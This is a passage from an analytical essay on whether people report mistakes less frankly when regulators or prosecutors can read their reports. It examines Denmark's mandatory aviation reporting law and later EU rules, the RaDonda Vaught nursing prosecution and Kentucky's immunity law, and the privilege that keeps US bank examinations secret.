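- The regulator's staff, and any outside experts they call in, commit a crime if they disclose a report. Freedom of information requests no longer apply.
- The regulator publishes reports based on what it receives, without details that could identify anyone.

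Accounts differ on whether gross negligence forfeits immunity. Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, wrote in a description of the system for EUROCONTROL that it does, and the governing party's spokesman told parliament the same. But the statute contains no such exception, and according to its explanatory notes, immunity covers even intentional or grossly negligent acts if no accident or concrete danger followed. The statute mentions only criminal penalties, whereas Naviair also promised its controllers protection from disciplinary measures. Controllers deciding whether to report would have relied more on what Naviair told them than on the explanatory notes.

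The official penalties were usually small. According to the notes, most of the offences were expected to carry fines of 1,500 to 3,000 kroner. But a controller could also lose their licence, and a newspaper story could do more damage than the fine.

The duty to report applies separately to everyone involved. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller keeps immunity only by reporting it too, regardless of who reports first. This gives people a strong reason to report any event that somebody else noticed. The regulator doubted that the duty would work for other events, because usually only the person involved knows about a minor mistake. Without secrecy, it expected to receive only reports of events it would have heard about from others anyway. The simple model of a person deciding whether to report gives the same result for events that nobody else noticed.

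### What happened to reports

Naviair received 20 reports from controllers in the first 24 hours and 980 in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. But controllers had previously reported only losses of separation. The new list of reportable events also included departures from procedures and clearances, aircraft or vehicles on a runway without permission, and failures of radio, radar and data systems, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024).

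Naviair warns against comparing the two totals and recommends looking at losses of separation, which controllers had to report under both systems. Reports of these rose from about 15 a year to 40–50 a year two years after the law took effect, an increase of 25 to 35, whereas the total rose by 965. Nearly all of the total increase therefore came from events that controllers had not previously had to report.

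A threefold rise is still large, and it came in the kind of event for which controllers had faced punishment. If the true number of losses of separation did not change, controllers had previously reported at most 30% to 38% of them. An automatic count from radar, like the one that American centres introduced in the 1980s, would have shown whether the true number changed and how many losses controllers still failed to report.

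The evidence does not show whether pilots' reporting returned to its 1996 level. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an international conference, describes a rise of more than 75% in the category that replaced pilots' old reports. This rise cannot be compared with the earlier fall from 356 to 139, because the two sets of figures cannot have been compiled on the same basis. The regulator received 3,617 reports in 2002, of which about 69%, or 2,500, were in the pilots' category. If that was 75% more than before, the regulator had previously been receiving about 1,400 a year, ten times the bill's figure for 1999. The bill's figures may cover only one type of report, or only some pilots.

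The higher level of reporting lasted. Christensen writes that the regulator had received 20,722 reports from all groups by late March 2007, or about 3,700 a year. Monthly totals ranged from 205 in December 2001 to 444 in September 2003. An increase caused by initial enthusiasm or a backlog of old complaints would have faded sooner.

Christensen's figures on private pilots who strayed onto runways show how hard such counts are to interpret. After the regulator ran a campaign on the problem in autumn 2002, reported cases rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then fell to 31, 18 and 9 over the next three years. The regulator took the figures as a sign that safety was gradually improving, but the campaign could equally have made pilots more alert to the problem for a year or two, after which they lost interest in reporting it.

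Nobody seems to have compared the wording of reports from before and after 2001, so the evidence for greater frankness is mostly indirect. Naviair found that human mistakes were the root cause of most of the incidents it investigated, which suggests that controllers reported events that reflected badly on them. It also acknowledges that some controllers felt blamed when they read the conclusions.

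### Duty, immunity and secrecy arrived together

Every part of the law should have increased reporting. In the model, the duty to report raised *Q*, the penalty for concealment. Because colleagues had the same duty, it also raised *f*, the chance of discovery. Immunity and secrecy lowered *P*, the penalty people expect if they report. These changes all took effect on the same day, so we cannot tell from the rise in reports how much each one contributed.

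Denmark could not easily have introduced a duty to report, immunity and secrecy one at a time. The European Convention on Human Rights limits a state's power to make people report their own offences and then punish them for what they reported, so a broad duty to report needed some form of immunity. The regulator also judged that it would get enough reports only if it promised both immunity and secrecy. Its evidence for secrecy was the fall in reporting after 1997, which is less clear than it first appears.

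The number of forms also fell from about twenty to four, and Naviair campaigned hard for the new system. Management wrote to every controller, and the company's incident investigators, who were working controllers themselves, briefed them all. Controllers asked whether they could trust the system, what Naviair would use the reports for, why they should do more paperwork, and why they should report situations they had simply dealt with. The last two questions are about effort and usefulness, which immunity does not improve. In Massachusetts, pressure from a regulator raised hospitals' reports almost as much as the threefold rise in Denmark, so the campaign could account for much of the Danish increase.

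Naviair also limited who could see a reporter's name. According to SKYbrary, reports go into a locked compartment that only the investigators can open, and investigators may name a reporter to management only in cases of gross negligence, substance abuse or doubts about competence. The last exception matters because the company can then retrain controllers, restrict the positions they work in or withdraw their certification. Naviair regards these as safety measures rather than penalties, but a controller worried about losing a job might not see much difference.

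A general European trend probably does not explain the Danish rise. In the mid-2000s, Flight International reported that European air traffic management had improved in every respect except incident reporting and data sharing. A senior EUROCONTROL official blamed the lack of legal protection in most countries for people who report incidents. However, Sweden had recorded far more events than Denmark without the Danish law, so a country can obtain many reports without this combination of duty, immunity and secrecy.

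The regulator's access cannot explain either the fall or the rise, because it was receiving reports the whole time. The Danish case is a more demanding test than Norway's reporting centre or NASA's system, since neither of those had power over the people who reported. The Danish regulator licensed pilots and controllers, and the law's drafters rejected anonymous reporting partly so that the regulator could contact reporters with questions.

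### The European rules that followed

Denmark's transport minister told parliament in Folketinget's *L 36* (2006) that the Danish system had served as a model for EU Directive 2003/42/EC. The directive, adopted in June 2003, required every member state to run a mandatory and confidential reporting system and to share its data with the others. Denmark had to amend its rules only slightly, for example to add reports from ground handling staff.

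The directive left many people afraid to report, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021). Countries also differed in what they required people to report, so their totals were not comparable. Some governments held back data from the shared European database because they feared that others would use it to compare their safety performance. Their behaviour resembled that of the airlines that had objected to publication in Denmark.

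The directive's confidentiality rules also limited national authorities and the EU's aviation safety agency to data without identifying details, so these bodies lacked information they needed to understand events. This supports the Danish regulator's argument that anonymised reports are of limited use for safety work.

Regulation 376/2014, which replaced the directive and has applied since November 2015, gives safety authorities and accident investigators full access to the European database but restricts how they may use the data. It also sets a common list of events that people must report and requires voluntary reporting schemes alongside the mandatory ones. Under an article quoted in *European Union Regulations*, people who report lose their protection if they commit wilful misconduct, or if they seriously disregard an obvious risk and fail badly in their professional duty. European law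 has increased regulators' access to reports while limiting punishment and disclosure to others.

After evaluating the years 2015 to 2019, the European Commission credited the regulation with more reports, of better quality and completeness, but also described difficulties in putting just culture into practice. More complete reports are an encouraging sign, though the regulation also introduced compulsory data fields and quality checks, which would make reports more complete even if their writers were no franker. Similarly, the common list could raise the number of reports by itself. Because the rules took effect across the EU at once, no member state could serve as a control group.

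The regulation remains the basis of European reporting, according to a 2026 paper for an ICAO meeting. In a more recent study, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, combined surveys of aviation staff with reports from the European database. Combining the same sources could show whether workplaces where staff fear punishment report less, although the study did not evaluate the regulation.

### What the public loses

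In the 2001 debate, Margrete Auken of the Socialist People's Party pointed out that secrecy can hide safety problems from passengers, and can also hide a regulator's failure to deal with them. She accepted that pilots should not have to incriminate themselves, but suspected that the bill protected the airlines more than the pilots. She thought the regulator could remove names and dates and release the rest, and she saw no harm if readers could then work out which airline was involved. She also wanted newspapers to be able to scrutinise the regulator.

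Jacob Buksti, the transport minister, replied that without confidentiality there would be no reports to release. Denmark's aviation industry was also too small for anonymity to work. The public aircraft register listed each aircraft's type and owner, so the regulator would have to remove the aircraft type, flight number and airports as well as the names, and the reports would then be of little use for safety work. Buksti also preferred a legal duty of secrecy to an exemption from the freedom of information law, because officials could still have chosen to release exempt reports, so nobody could have firmly promised pilots confidentiality.

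Buksti did make one concession, an amendment that obliged the regulator to publish reports with statistics, analysis and any recommendations. It appears in Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om ændring af lov om luftfart* (2001), the committee's report on the bill. Auken's party wanted the reports at least every six months, with a detailed breakdown by type of event. Buksti promised one every year or two, and the regulator ended up publishing annually. Until 2003 the reports were mainly statistical, and from 2004 they also described what the regulator had done in response.

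In 2006 another minister, Flemming Hansen, gave much the same answer when parliament asked about releasing the reports themselves. He added that the reports covered only minor disruptions and mistakes, and that the accident investigators still published their findings. A 2005 government review had concluded that the system was working as intended.

The Danish reply is convincing about pilots, who would have little reason to report a mistake that only they had noticed if a newspaper might print it. It is weaker about the airlines and the regulator. Statistics that the regulator compiles itself cannot show which reports it lost or which warnings it ignored. The American consumer group needed the raw reports to find gaps in the FAA's count of near collisions, and Danish officials would commit a crime by handing over such reports. An independent auditor, bound by the same duty of secrecy as the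 regulator's staff, could check the regulator's work without exposing any pilot.

In the 2020–21 session, the Danish parliament, Folketinget, passed an amendment that extended the statutory immunity to people who report under EU rules. The amendment also repealed the subsection that had contained the duty to publish in 2001, and instead gave the minister power to make rules on publication.

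## Whether prosecuting one person silences the rest: the Vaught case and others

Denmark's immunity for people who report and the American waiver for pilots who report to NASA both exclude accidents, so neither scheme shows how reporting changes when someone admits a fatal mistake and is then tried for it. RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, admitted a fatal mistake on the day she made it. A jury convicted her in 2022, and nursing organisations warned that other nurses would stop reporting. It is hard to establish whether they did, or what part her own report played in the prosecution.

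### From the mistake to the verdict

On 26 December 2017 a doctor at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville ordered a sedative, Versed, to calm Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient, before a scan. KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death* describes how Vaught typed "VE" into an electronic drug cabinet, not realising that it listed Versed under its generic name, midazolam. When the drug did not appear, she used an override that gave her access to many more drugs, typed the same two letters and took vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. She injected it and left. Staff found Murphey without a pulse about half an hour after Vaught had opened the cabinet, and Murphey died early the next morning.

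Another nurse noticed that the vial was the wrong one. Vaught immediately told the doctor and the nurse practitioner treating Murphey. She later told federal inspectors that she had filed a report in the hospital's incident system at about 4 p.m. that day. The hospital's director of risk management testified that Vaught had been upfront and distraught, according to Court TV (2022).

Inside the hospital, this candour led to at least one improvement. According to the hospital's account in the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), a working group began meeting on 19 January 2018 and decided that nurses should no longer be able to obtain vecuronium by override. However, NewsChannel 5 reported from the trial that a nurse educator testified that nothing had changed until federal inspectors arrived.

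The hospital did not report the error to state or federal regulators, and Murphey's death certificate gave natural causes. Someone at the medical examiner's office told inspectors that a doctor had mentioned a possible medication error, but only as hearsay and without naming a drug. The hospital reached a settlement that barred Murphey's family from discussing her death publicly.

The hospital dismissed Vaught on 3 January. In an interview with Mateus (2024) for the World Socialist Web Site, which had campaigned on her behalf, she said that the hospital sent her termination letter to the state nursing board. The letter mentioned a serious safety event but not a death. If she is right, the hospital alerted the body that could take away her licence but left out the most important fact.

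The wording of the law may partly explain the hospital's silence. Since 2009 Tennessee had required hospitals to report only abuse, neglect and misappropriation to the health department. The risk director testified that Vanderbilt did not regard a medication mix-up as neglect at the time. That interpretation suited the hospital's interests, but the rule also meant that managers could not report an honest error without accusing their own nurse of neglect. A neutral category, such as unexpected death, would have removed that obstacle.

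The error then became known to one authority after another.

| When | Who learned of the error | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Doctors and managers, from Vaught | The hospital dismissed her |
| August 2018 | State licensing investigators, in an interview with Vaught | They wrote in October that they would take no action |
| October 2018 | State and federal health officials, from an anonymous tip | Federal inspectors visited the hospital |
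| Late 2018 | The Tennessee Bureau of Investigation, from the health department | A criminal investigation |
| November 2018 | The public, from the inspectors' report | National press coverage |

A grand jury indicted Vaught on 1 February 2019 for reckless homicide and abuse of an impaired adult. In September the health department reversed its decision and began disciplinary proceedings, and in July 2021 the nursing board revoked her licence and fined her $3,000, according to a timeline by UT CLE. On 25 March 2022 the jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide, a lesser offence, and of gross neglect of an impaired adult. She faced up to eight years in prison, but on 13 May the judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

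### What set the prosecution in motion

Vaught's incident report stayed inside the hospital for months and led to no criminal inquiry. NewsChannel 5 reported that agents began investigating about 11 months after the death because of a tip. So the case did not start with a regulator reading the log, and it might never have started without the tip.

Vaught believes the tip came from within the health department because it contained details she had given only to the department's investigators. If so, her candour with a regulator led to her trial. If a colleague at the hospital sent the tip, the case would have started even if she had refused to speak to investigators. FreshRN's *Nurse Arrested* (2022), a detailed account by a nurse, suggests that the tip reads like the work of an experienced health professional who knew the case closely, which fits either explanation.

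Vaught says she told state investigators everything in a recorded two-hour interview, and that they replied that they had more dangerous people to pursue. The regulator could have ended her career but initially took no action. That decision protected her for less than a year, because it did not bind the prosecutor or even the regulator itself. An employee deciding how much to tell an inspector therefore has to consider what every other authority might do with the answer, even if the inspector means well.

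Vaught told Mateus that there would have been no crime if the hospital had reported the error and analysed it properly. That is possible, but it is her opinion about what prosecutors would have done. She is also mistaken in saying that the hospital did not analyse the causes, since its patient safety staff described an analysis to the inspectors. The inspectors complained that this analysis was incomplete and had not led to adequate precautions.

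The inspection changed the hospital's rules on external reporting. The federal agency threatened to suspend Medicare payments, then accepted a plan of correction on 29 November 2018, according to Nashville Medical News' *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan* (2018). Under the plan, a committee would check every week whether any event had to be reported to the state. Staff would have to tell the medical examiner about deaths involving medication errors and record the conversation in the patient's file. Regulator access may therefore have led managers to report more, whatever effect the later prosecution had on nurses' reporting.

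### What the jury heard

Vaught says that state agents obtained her incident report and used it, together with her confession, to have the official cause of death changed. This does not mean that the jury saw it. Court TV's account of the second day of the trial describes a great deal of evidence without mentioning the report:

- A state agent testified that, according to the cabinet's records, Vaught had taken out Versed six times before the error.
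- An FBI examiner had found vecuronium in the vial and in one of the two syringes.
- A doctor testified that Vaught had told him about the mistake.
- The risk director described what the hospital had learned about the mix-up.
- A state health investigator testified about her interview with Vaught, and prosecutors played the recording.

Jurors had already heard a recording of Vaught's interview with the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation. NewsChannel 5 later reported that this was the only time they heard her voice, which conflicts with the last item on the list. Court TV's account is probably right, because it describes what she said on the second recording, including the dose she thought she had given.

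Prosecutors could also read the federal inspectors' findings, which became public about two months before the indictment. A later court filing included many of the same details, such as the override and the failure to monitor the patient. But state agents had interviewed Vaught and other employees themselves, so the overlap does not show that prosecutors depended on the inspectors. The health investigator's recording is the evidence most clearly linked to a regulator.

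The case is therefore a warning more about what people say to regulators than about what they write in a log. Vaught's first report briefly described something her colleagues already knew. In later interviews, she told investigators about her reasoning, distractions and regrets. She told the state bureau that she should not have used the override and should have given the medication her full attention, according to NewsChannel 5's *TBI report on nurse killing patient*. An analyst needs such statements to find causes, but a prosecutor can use them to prove negligence.

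If other nurses learned from Vaught's case, they might keep filing reports but bring a lawyer or decline to answer follow-up questions, a change that a count of reports would not show. Vaught's lawyer pointed out at the trial that a Vanderbilt lawyer was present whenever the health investigator interviewed a hospital employee. Because the hospital's lawyers protect the hospital, their presence could make employees more cautious even if they do not fear for themselves.

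### The case for prosecuting her

Prosecutors argued that Vaught had not made an ordinary slip. In a 2019 filing they listed at least ten mistakes, according to the Associated Press' *Records*. She did not call the pharmacy before using the override, although there was no emergency. She went past several warnings on the cabinet's screen that the drug was a paralysing agent. The drug came as a powder, whereas Versed is a liquid, and she read the mixing instructions on the vial without reading the drug's name. The vial's cap carried another warning. She then left Murphey unmonitored.

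After the verdict, the district attorney's office counted "17 egregious actions, and inactions", KFF Health News' *Why Nurses Are Raging and Quitting After the RaDonda Vaught Verdict* reports. The office also noted that the jury, which included a nurse and another health professional, took less than four hours to reach its verdict. Some nurses agreed with the conviction. Scott Shelp, who runs a small YouTube channel about nursing, argued that no competent nurse would have made this error and that the profession should remove nurses dishonest enough to hide mistakes.

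Conditions at the hospital may partly explain several of the alleged failures. A former colleague testified that all Vanderbilt nurses were having delays at the cabinets in late 2017 and could use overrides to get around them. Confined Space's *Will Conviction of a Nurse Increase Medical Errors* (2022), a workplace safety blog article that opposed the verdict, adds that nurses had used overrides to obtain 20 different medications for Murphey during her stay, and that the imaging area had no scanner for checking a drug against a patient's wristband. The federal inspectors found that the hospital's policies did not specify how, or how often, nurses should monitor patients after giving them drugs.

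EUROCONTROL's substitution test is whether someone else in the same position would probably have done the same. Many of Vaught's colleagues would have used the override, but presumably far fewer would have prepared and injected the drug without once reading its name. A supporter of just culture could call that gross negligence, accept some penalty for Vaught and still object to a criminal trial. The health department's treatment of the hospital is harder to defend on these terms. A state agent testified that the department thought Vanderbilt bore a "heavy burden of responsibility", yet the department did not discipline the hospital, because a department lawyer had advised that discipline required gross negligence.

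The case need not frighten a nurse who caught a mistake before it harmed anyone, because a homicide charge requires a death. Silence probably would not have helped Vaught, because another nurse had seen the vial and the cabinet had recorded the withdrawal.

Suppose, in the simple model of a person deciding whether to report, that fear of prosecution adds 4 to the penalty people expect if they report a harmful error. It should also add 4 to the penalty they expect if they hide the error and someone finds out, since prosecutors can charge them either way. In the earlier example, *P* rises from 2 to 6 and *Q* from 10 to 14, so the chance of discovery at which reporting becomes worthwhile rises from 0.2 to 6/14, or about 0.43. An error as visible as Vaught's would still be worth reporting, but a harmful error with a 30% chance of discovery no longer would be. If nurses respond to the real risk,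 the verdict should therefore mainly suppress reports of harmful errors that only one person knows about. It would suppress reports of near misses only if nurses overestimate the risk.

### What people predicted

Many people expected nurses to overestimate the risk of prosecution. The American Nurses Association's *Statement in Response to the Conviction of Nurse RaDonda Vaught*, issued jointly with the Tennessee Nurses Association, condemned "criminalizing the honest reporting of mistakes". The American Association of Critical-Care Nurses (AACN, 2022) argued that punishing errors leads people to hide problems. Linda Aiken, a professor of nursing and sociology at the University of Pennsylvania, called the case an outlier but told KFF Health News that everybody agreed it would reduce reporting of errors and near misses. She predicted that no nurse would now admit to almost giving the wrong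 drug.

Nurses interviewed by Fortune (2022) likewise believed that their colleagues would be much less likely to report their own errors or near misses. Like the hospital executives surveyed in 2002–03, all these people were predicting how others would behave. The associations also represent nurses, who have an interest in not facing prosecution. They may be right, but their agreement adds little to the evidence because they were all drawing on the same general belief that punishment discourages reporting.

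### What anyone measured

For *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*, Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight nurses at an academic hospital soon after the sentence. They recruited the nurses between 15 May and 30 July 2022, through posters and through nurses who had already taken part. The nurses worked in seven specialties and had at least nine years' experience. Each gave one interview of 30 to 60 minutes about medical errors and how the publicity had affected their work.

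All eight agreed that the publicity might affect the timely reporting of errors. They thought nurses might hesitate to report errors, play them down or blame someone else, and one expected nurses to be reluctant to report even minor errors. All of these responses would make reporting less candid, but only hesitancy to report would reduce the number of reports.

The study describes itself as one of the few to quantify the effect of the publicity, but eight interviews at one hospital cannot measure it. Nurses who felt strongly about the case were more likely to volunteer, and nobody had interviewed the same nurses before the verdict. The nurses' clearest statements about their own behaviour concerned patient care. Some said they would wait for a doctor's written order instead of accepting a spoken one, even if this delayed treatment, and one said they would be more careful with overrides.

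The interviews are more useful as evidence of what frightened these nurses. They talked at length about the hospital, which had dismissed Vaught and, as they saw it, failed to stand by her. Some said managers had disciplined or threatened them over minor mistakes that nobody would have noticed without their reports. Employers can do this without any involvement from prosecutors, regulators or the press. The disputes over airlines' reporting programmes in 2006–08 were also mainly about employers disciplining staff. If nurses did become more reluctant to report after the verdict, some of that reluctance may be a reaction to how quickly Vaught lost her job.

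Paradiso (2022) points out in *Rebuilding trust in just culture* that nurses were also afraid before the trial. Dekeseredy and colleagues cite a Washington State Nurses Association survey from about 2011, after Kimberly Hiatt, a nurse who had made a fatal drug error but had not faced a criminal trial, died by suicide. Half of the nurses felt that an error would be held against them, and nearly a third were hesitant to report errors because of punitive measures and managers' reactions. Without an earlier survey of the same group, a 2022 survey showing similar fear would therefore reveal little about the effect of Vaught's conviction.

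The available information on actual reports suggests the opposite. For *What's changed 1 year after RaDonda Vaught's conviction* (2023), Becker's Hospital Review asked leaders at four health systems how the case had affected their safety work. Two of the systems, Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey and Cleveland Clinic, said that staff had reported more errors over the past year. Cleveland Clinic described a steady rise in the rate of reported events over nine months. Neither system gave figures.

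Hackensack and Cleveland Clinic both had other reasons to expect more reports. Covid-19 cases had declined, which left staff more time to fill in forms. Hackensack had connected its patient records to its reporting system, so clinicians no longer had to switch between the two. It had also begun to recognise one employee each month for reporting a problem before it caused serious harm. Cleveland Clinic attributed its increase to its own safety strategy and just culture. If such changes alone would have raised reports by 30%, and fear after the verdict cut that higher number by 15%, the total would still have risen by about 10%.

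The leaders who agreed to talk may also run unusually good programmes, and they had an interest in describing them as successful. Even so, their accounts count against Aiken's prediction taken literally, because nurses at these two systems did not stop reporting. The nurses may still have become moderately less candid, particularly when writing about their own part in an error.

Neither the interviews nor the executives' accounts compare reports of the same type of event before and after March 2022, so the predicted chilling effect remains unproved. Hospitals could test it with data they already collect. Drug cabinets record every override, and wristband scanners record attempts to give a patient the wrong drug. Researchers could calculate what share of these recorded mistakes nurses also reported, similar to the radar counts in air traffic control.

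The indictment in February 2019 would be a better starting point than the verdict, because it came about a year before the pandemic disrupted American hospitals, and they were still recovering when the verdict came. Fortune also dates the damage to nurses' trust from when prosecutors charged Vaught. If fear of prosecution suppresses reporting, the reported share should have fallen during 2019, perhaps most sharply in Tennessee. A fall only after March 2022 would suggest that nurses were responding to the conviction and the publicity around it.

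### Prosecutions elsewhere

At least one American nurse faced criminal charges over a drug error before Vaught. In 2006 Wisconsin charged Julie Thao with a felony after she gave a 16-year-old in labour an epidural drug through a vein and the patient died. Thao pleaded no contest to two misdemeanours and received probation, according to FreshRN. The effect of such prosecutions on reporting is hard to measure statistically, because they are rare and each coincides with many other changes in hospitals.

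A Dutch case involved a near miss, which is closer to what an incident log usually records. In December 1998, a Delta airliner at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport abandoned its take-off when the crew saw a towed aircraft crossing the runway in poor visibility. Nobody was hurt, but prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers. Aviation safety specialists often say that controllers' reports then fell by about half.

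A fall of that size is plausible. The Dutch controllers faced trial for the kind of event a safety department most needs reported, so their colleagues had more reason to be afraid than a nurse who has caught her own mistake. But the similar fall among Danish pilots seems to have begun before the event the regulator blamed for it, so the Dutch figure would be stronger evidence if yearly counts accompanied it. Any fall would also combine the effects of the charges, the publicity and the prospect of a conviction.

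In 2015, a British jury convicted Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician, of gross negligence manslaughter over the death of six-year-old Jack Adcock from sepsis. When the High Court approved her removal from the medical register in January 2018, many doctors came to believe that prosecutors had used the reflective notes in her training portfolio, where trainees write about their mistakes to learn from them. Some said they would stop writing such notes candidly. The organisation that had supported her defence replied that the notes in her portfolio were not part of the evidence before the jury. The Court of Appeal restored her to the register that August.

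The doctors' belief resembles the belief that Vaught went to prison, or nearly did, for filing a report. In both cases, people outside the courtroom thought a confidential or internal document had played a larger part than the evidence supports. Correcting them may not undo the harm, because people who have never read the trial record will decide what to write based on what colleagues tell them. Researchers could also use reflective notes to test candour directly, by comparing how often trainees admitted a specific error of their own before and after January 2018.

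### Kentucky's immunity law

In March 2024 Kentucky's legislature passed House Bill 159, which gives health workers immunity from criminal liability for harm resulting from an act or omission in providing care, except in cases of gross negligence or wilful, malicious or intentional misconduct. Dekeseredy and colleagues describe it as the first state law to respond to the Vaught case in this way.

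Kentucky's law might not have protected Vaught, because it makes an exception for gross negligence. Her jury found gross neglect, and the prosecution argued that she had fallen far below the normal standard of care. A nurse there who makes a similar error still cannot be sure of avoiding a trial, because a prosecutor and perhaps a jury would have to decide how serious the negligence was. The law protects nurses more reliably for lesser errors, but prosecutors were already very unlikely to bring charges for those. It may therefore change nurses' beliefs about the risk of prosecution more than it changes the risk itself.

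The Kentucky law also covers only criminal punishment. A hospital can still dismiss a nurse, a board can revoke her licence, and a patient can sue. Vaught lost her job more than a year before her indictment and her licence eight months before her conviction, so a Kentucky nurse could lose both without any criminal case. If the nurses whom Dekeseredy and colleagues interviewed are typical, the law would do little to reduce nurses' fear of their employers.

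Kentucky's law, however, does not restrict what a regulator may read, so researchers can use it to test the effect of criminal immunity alone. They could not do this with Denmark's combined reform or Norway's change in who read the reports. A fair comparison would track the share of automatically recorded drug errors that nurses also reported, in Kentucky and in neighbouring states, before and after the law took effect. It would also have to establish how many Kentucky nurses had heard of the law.

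## What banks tell their examiners, and how scrutiny changes what they write down

American bank examiners may read almost any record a bank keeps and can penalise the bank for what they find, but they keep this information secret from the public and, where they can, from the courts. If people write less frankly when a powerful regulator can read their work, banks are a good place to look for the effect.

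### Access in exchange for secrecy

Bank examiners see far more than an incident log. Every large bank has resident examiners, and the largest have hundreds, according to *The Bank Examination Problem, and How to Fix It* (2024), a critical paper from the Bank Policy Institute, an association of large American banks. Examiners read board minutes and interview directors. M&T, a regional bank, went through 27 examinations by six agencies in 2016. It supplied more than 225,000 pages before the examiners' visits and over 100,000 more during them.

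In return, the agencies keep almost everything secret. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, treats examination records as its own property. Its rules forbid banks to disclose them without written permission (Dorsey & Whitney, *The Bank Examination Privilege*, 2017). In 1997 the OCC directed a bank's lawyers to withhold 12 years of examination reports that a judge was due to inspect in private. Congress has also exempted such reports from the Freedom of Information Act.

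This secrecy began as a protection against panic. Tahyar (2018), in *Are Banking Regulators Special?*, traces bank examinations back two centuries, to a time when a rumour could start a run on a bank. Regulators would have this reason to keep examinations secret even if every banker were frank, so the survival of the secrecy is little evidence that candour depends on it. Tahyar, a lawyer at Davis Polk & Wardwell, also finds the legal basis for the secrecy surprisingly thin. The rule against disclosure by banks rests on a regulation from the late 1960s, which relied on a general statute about government property.

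### What the privilege protects

Courts defend the secrecy mainly on the grounds that banks need it to be candid with examiners. The leading ruling is *In Re Subpoena Served Upon the Comptroller of the Currency* (1992), from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Shareholders had sued Fleet/Norstar, a company that owned several banks, alleging that its officers had played down bad property loans in New England. They wanted the regulators' examination reports and the examiners' notes of interviews with bank staff.

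The court reasoned that supervision is a continuous, informal conversation that seldom ends in formal action. In 1991 the OCC issued 83 cease-and-desist orders while supervising about 3,800 banks. The court held that supervision needs forthcoming bankers and frank examiners, and that these conditions "simply could not be met as well" without a privilege, a right to withhold evidence from a lawsuit. It supported this claim with earlier rulings but cited no evidence that bankers had ever told examiners less after a disclosure.

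The bank examination privilege exists partly to keep bank employees open with examiners, but it covers only examiners' opinions and recommendations, not facts, and a judge can override it for good cause. In the Fleet case, the court sent the dispute over the examination reports back to the lower court but ordered the agencies to hand over the factual parts of the interview notes. The shareholders could therefore read much of what Fleet's employees had told examiners. Judges must weigh five factors before overriding the privilege, including whether disclosure would make government employees timid, but none of the factors concerns timidity among bank employees.

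Documents that banks write themselves have even less protection. In *Lundy v. Interfirst Corp* (1985), heard in the federal trial court in Washington, the Comptroller claimed no privilege for papers a bank had submitted during its examination. An incident log is mostly factual and comes from the bank, so this privilege would probably do little to keep it out of court.

Even the examiners' opinions are less protected than the 1992 ruling suggests, according to *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn't Work as Intended* by Epstein, a lawyer who has written a treatise on the subject. The protection depends on the type of lawsuit. Judges created the privilege and Congress has never put it into a statute, so federal courts apply it to claims under federal law but use state rules for claims under state law. Delaware protects examination records strictly, whereas Michigan's supreme court has held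 that state officers can testify about them.

In a Kentucky case over state-law claims, a federal judge found that records of examinations by two federal agencies had no protection. The parties settled while the agencies were asking the judge to reconsider. West Virginia law would have kept certain records from the state's banking regulator secret, but a court in Texas applied the federal privilege instead and ordered their release for good cause. Congress has given banks firmer protection on narrower points. For example, banks can show examiners confidential legal advice and keep the right to withhold it from opponents in court.

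Epstein concludes that a bank often cannot know during an examination whether the results will come out in a later lawsuit. If candour depended heavily on the privilege, this uncertainty should already have made bankers less candid. Perhaps it has, or perhaps few bankers know about the gaps. Banks may also answer examiners mainly because they have to. Neither the judges nor the critics cite any measurement of what bankers hold back. Researchers with access to supervisory files could measure it by comparing how fully banks answered the same federal examiners in states with strong and weak protection.

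Tahyar objects that much of the secrecy protects regulators from public accountability. It also leaves banks with little recourse against examiners. The Bank Policy Institute complains that examiners can downgrade a bank's management rating on loosely defined grounds, which can raise the bank's insurance premiums and block mergers. Banks rarely appeal because they fear retaliation in later examinations. The institute also says that deadlines for fixing problems have shortened, including for problems a bank found itself. It speaks for the banks under examination, so its account is partisan. But if it is right, secrecy has not removed banks' main reason for caution, which is what the examiner can do to them.

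### Strict, absent and visiting examiners

Studies of bank supervision mostly measure the accuracy of banks' official figures, not how frankly staff write. *Financial statements and reality*, an analysis of revisions to the accounts that American banks file each quarter, found that banks with new or emerging problems often significantly under-reported them, intentionally or not. Examinations did much to uncover these problems.

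Costello, Granja and Weber (2019), in *Do Strict Regulators Increase the Transparency of Banks?*, tested whether banks report more transparently under a stricter regulator. Many American banks have both a state and a federal supervisor. The researchers measured each state regulator's strictness by comparing its confidential ratings with those that federal regulators gave the same banks. They looked at how often banks had to correct accounting errors that had inflated their capital.

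Banks under stricter state regulators were significantly more likely to make such corrections, and they reported lower income. The sample covered 2001 to 2010. The effect grew stronger in 2007, at the first signs of the housing crisis, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Would Stricter Regulators Prevent the Next Financial Crisis?* It weakened after 2008, probably because lenient regulators had become more vigilant too.

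These corrections show that strict regulators could still find enough in banks' records to prove the official figures wrong, but not that bankers volunteered anything. If staff had responded to a strict regulator by no longer writing down certain problems, those problems might never have led to a correction. The method can therefore detect better enforcement, but it would miss this chilling effect.

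In 1983, a regional supervisor of savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans, moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas. Of its 48 supervisory staff, 37 left rather than move. Two field agents had to watch almost 500 institutions, many of which went two or three years without a comprehensive examination. Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left* (2020) describes the episode, summarising research by John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche, economists at the Federal Reserve.

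Kandrac and Schlusche compared these institutions with similar ones in other regions and with commercial banks in the same region. The unsupervised institutions raised the share of their assets in risky property investments by about 7 percentage points. The lack of supervision led to about 24 additional failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion. The institutions also used accounting tricks to inflate the capital they reported.

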